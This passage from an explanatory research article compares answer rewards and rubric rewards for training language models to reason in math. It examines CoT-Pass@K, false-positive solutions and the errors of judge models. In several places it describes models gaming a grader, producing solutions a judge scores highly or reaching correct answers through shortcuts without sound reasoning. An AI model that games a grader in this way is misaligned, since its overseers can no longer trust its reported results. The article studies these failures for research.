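Gemini also wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions used to train the rubric model and judged the results. A model trained this way might learn to produce solutions that Gemini scores highly rather than learn to reason. The human labels give little sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained model. Of the solutions people considered faulty, Gemini wrongly accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other model.

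But the same labels show a much smaller improvement than the headline figures. Among solutions with correct answers, people found faults in 152 of 403 from the answer-trained model (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The rubric-trained model's solutions also covered more questions (139 compared with 121), which would have raised its share of faults if the additional questions were harder.

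A modest change in typical solutions can still have a large effect on pass@1024, which requires only one success. If the chance of a sound solution to a hard problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one sound solution in 1,024 independent samples rises from 10% to 64%. The human labels are more relevant to someone who will read only one solution.

A fixed rubric model may also become a worse guide as training continues. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could undervalue valid methods that the improving model discovers. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes the same weakness in fixed reward models and proposes rubrics that change during training. It also calls math problems hard to exploit for reward, whereas Mang and colleagues consider false positives a form of exploitation. The disagreement is largely about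 the goal, because a model that can't easily fake a correct answer to a hard problem may still reach one without the argument a reader wants.

### Do answer rewards improve reasoning too?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for answer rewards. It responds to the observation that a model usually solves more problems on its first attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up or overtakes it. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

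Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's late successes were lucky guesses. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. A problem counts as solved only if at least one of K solutions has both a correct final answer and sound reasoning. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and d of them meet both conditions, the estimate is

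CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the n solutions. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of K solutions contains no sound one. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula but counts every answer match. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions, of which 4 have the right answer and 1 of those is sound. For K = 4, pass@K is 73% and CoT-Pass@K is 25%.

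One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with answer rewards on 17,000 math problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up in ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 samples in CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the original model couldn't have memorized because they appeared after its training.

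The advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and the AMC, and absent on Minerva, a set with many physics problems. When Wen and colleagues tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, even CoT-Pass@K showed no clear difference at large K. They suspect such a model already has most of the reasoning that answer rewards can teach. Similar models did improve at large K on programming tasks, where the reward comes from running the code on tests. Guessing is much less likely to pass those tests than to produce a correct short numerical answer.

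### Why answer rewards help, and where they stop

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should encourage sound reasoning. In the training method they studied, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. In the earlier example, 10% of attempts are sound and always reach the correct answer, while faulty ones reach it 5% of the time. Sound attempts receive a reward of 1 and faulty ones receive 0.05 on average, compared with an overall average of 0.145, so training shifts the model toward sound reasoning. Their proof requires only that sound reasoning be more likely than faulty reasoning to give the correct answer.

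A faulty attempt that reaches the correct answer also earns 1, so the average hides whether faulty attempts succeed through luck or through a shortcut that always works on the problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 attempts, 100 are sound, 45 use such a shortcut, and 855 fail. If the model learns to imitate the 145 successful attempts in proportion, 69% of its next solutions will be sound and 31% will use the shortcut. Every solution will then reach the correct answer and earn the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from the reward. If the 45 had instead succeeded through independent luck, another round of training would have cut the faulty share to about 2%.

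When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, they saw a similar plateau. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time. The judge found sound reasoning more often than at the start, but for the median question it passed only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that answer rewards alone may not be able to remove the remaining faults in reasoning.

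The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues find that training with answer rewards improves a model's reasoning, and Mang and colleagues find that rubric rewards improve it more than answer rewards do. Both report that many correct answers still rest on faulty reasoning after training with answer rewards. The share is about 30% for the median training question in one study and 38% among the human-checked solutions in the other. The models, problems and graders differ, so the two figures may be similar by coincidence.

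The older GSM8K results are less favorable to answer rewards. For models that had already imitated human solutions, training on answer matches reduced final-answer errors from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the trace error rate stayed about the same, going from 11.4% to 12.1%. This fits the idea that answer rewards help most when a model still has much basic reasoning to learn. Another possible reason is that the method only imitated successes, which may be less effective than discouraging failures.

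A more serious uncertainty is that both newer studies rely on model judges to grade very large numbers of samples. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,024 solutions to a problem are false positives. If a judge misses 3% of faulty solutions, as Gemini did in the comparison with human labels, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one of the 50. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting results that require all three verdicts to be favorable, but a judge that misses a flaw once may well miss it again. Wen and colleagues also checked some of the original model's rejected solutions by hand and agreed that the errors were real. In one, the model treats a rhombus as a square because its diagonals are perpendicular.

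Some of the gap could also come from style. The judge's instructions list missing steps as a fault, so the judge may reject a short solution with correct but incomplete reasoning from the original model. A trained model that writes out more of its reasoning would then score higher even if it found the answer the same way.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the written reasoning supports the answer at all. A second model receives the question and the reasoning and has to predict the answer. If it can't, the reasoning leaves out something essential. The test should expose many unexplained jumps, but it would probably pass "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens", since the answer it gives is obvious. The researchers also train a model to answer without reasoning. If that model did equally well, the written steps would probably not be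 what produces the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares process and outcome rewards in small models, describes a wider shift toward evaluating reasoning separately from answers.

Faulty solutions can still be useful for training. Wen and colleagues trained copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of reinforcement learning and tested the copies on the AIME. Solutions from later stages produced better models, even when the training set contained only solutions that the judge had rejected. This looks like the opposite of the Math23K result, where false equations made the solver worse. The form of the rationale may explain much of the difference. One wrong operation in a short equation changes the whole method, but a long explanation with one bad step can still contain many good steps for a model to imitate.
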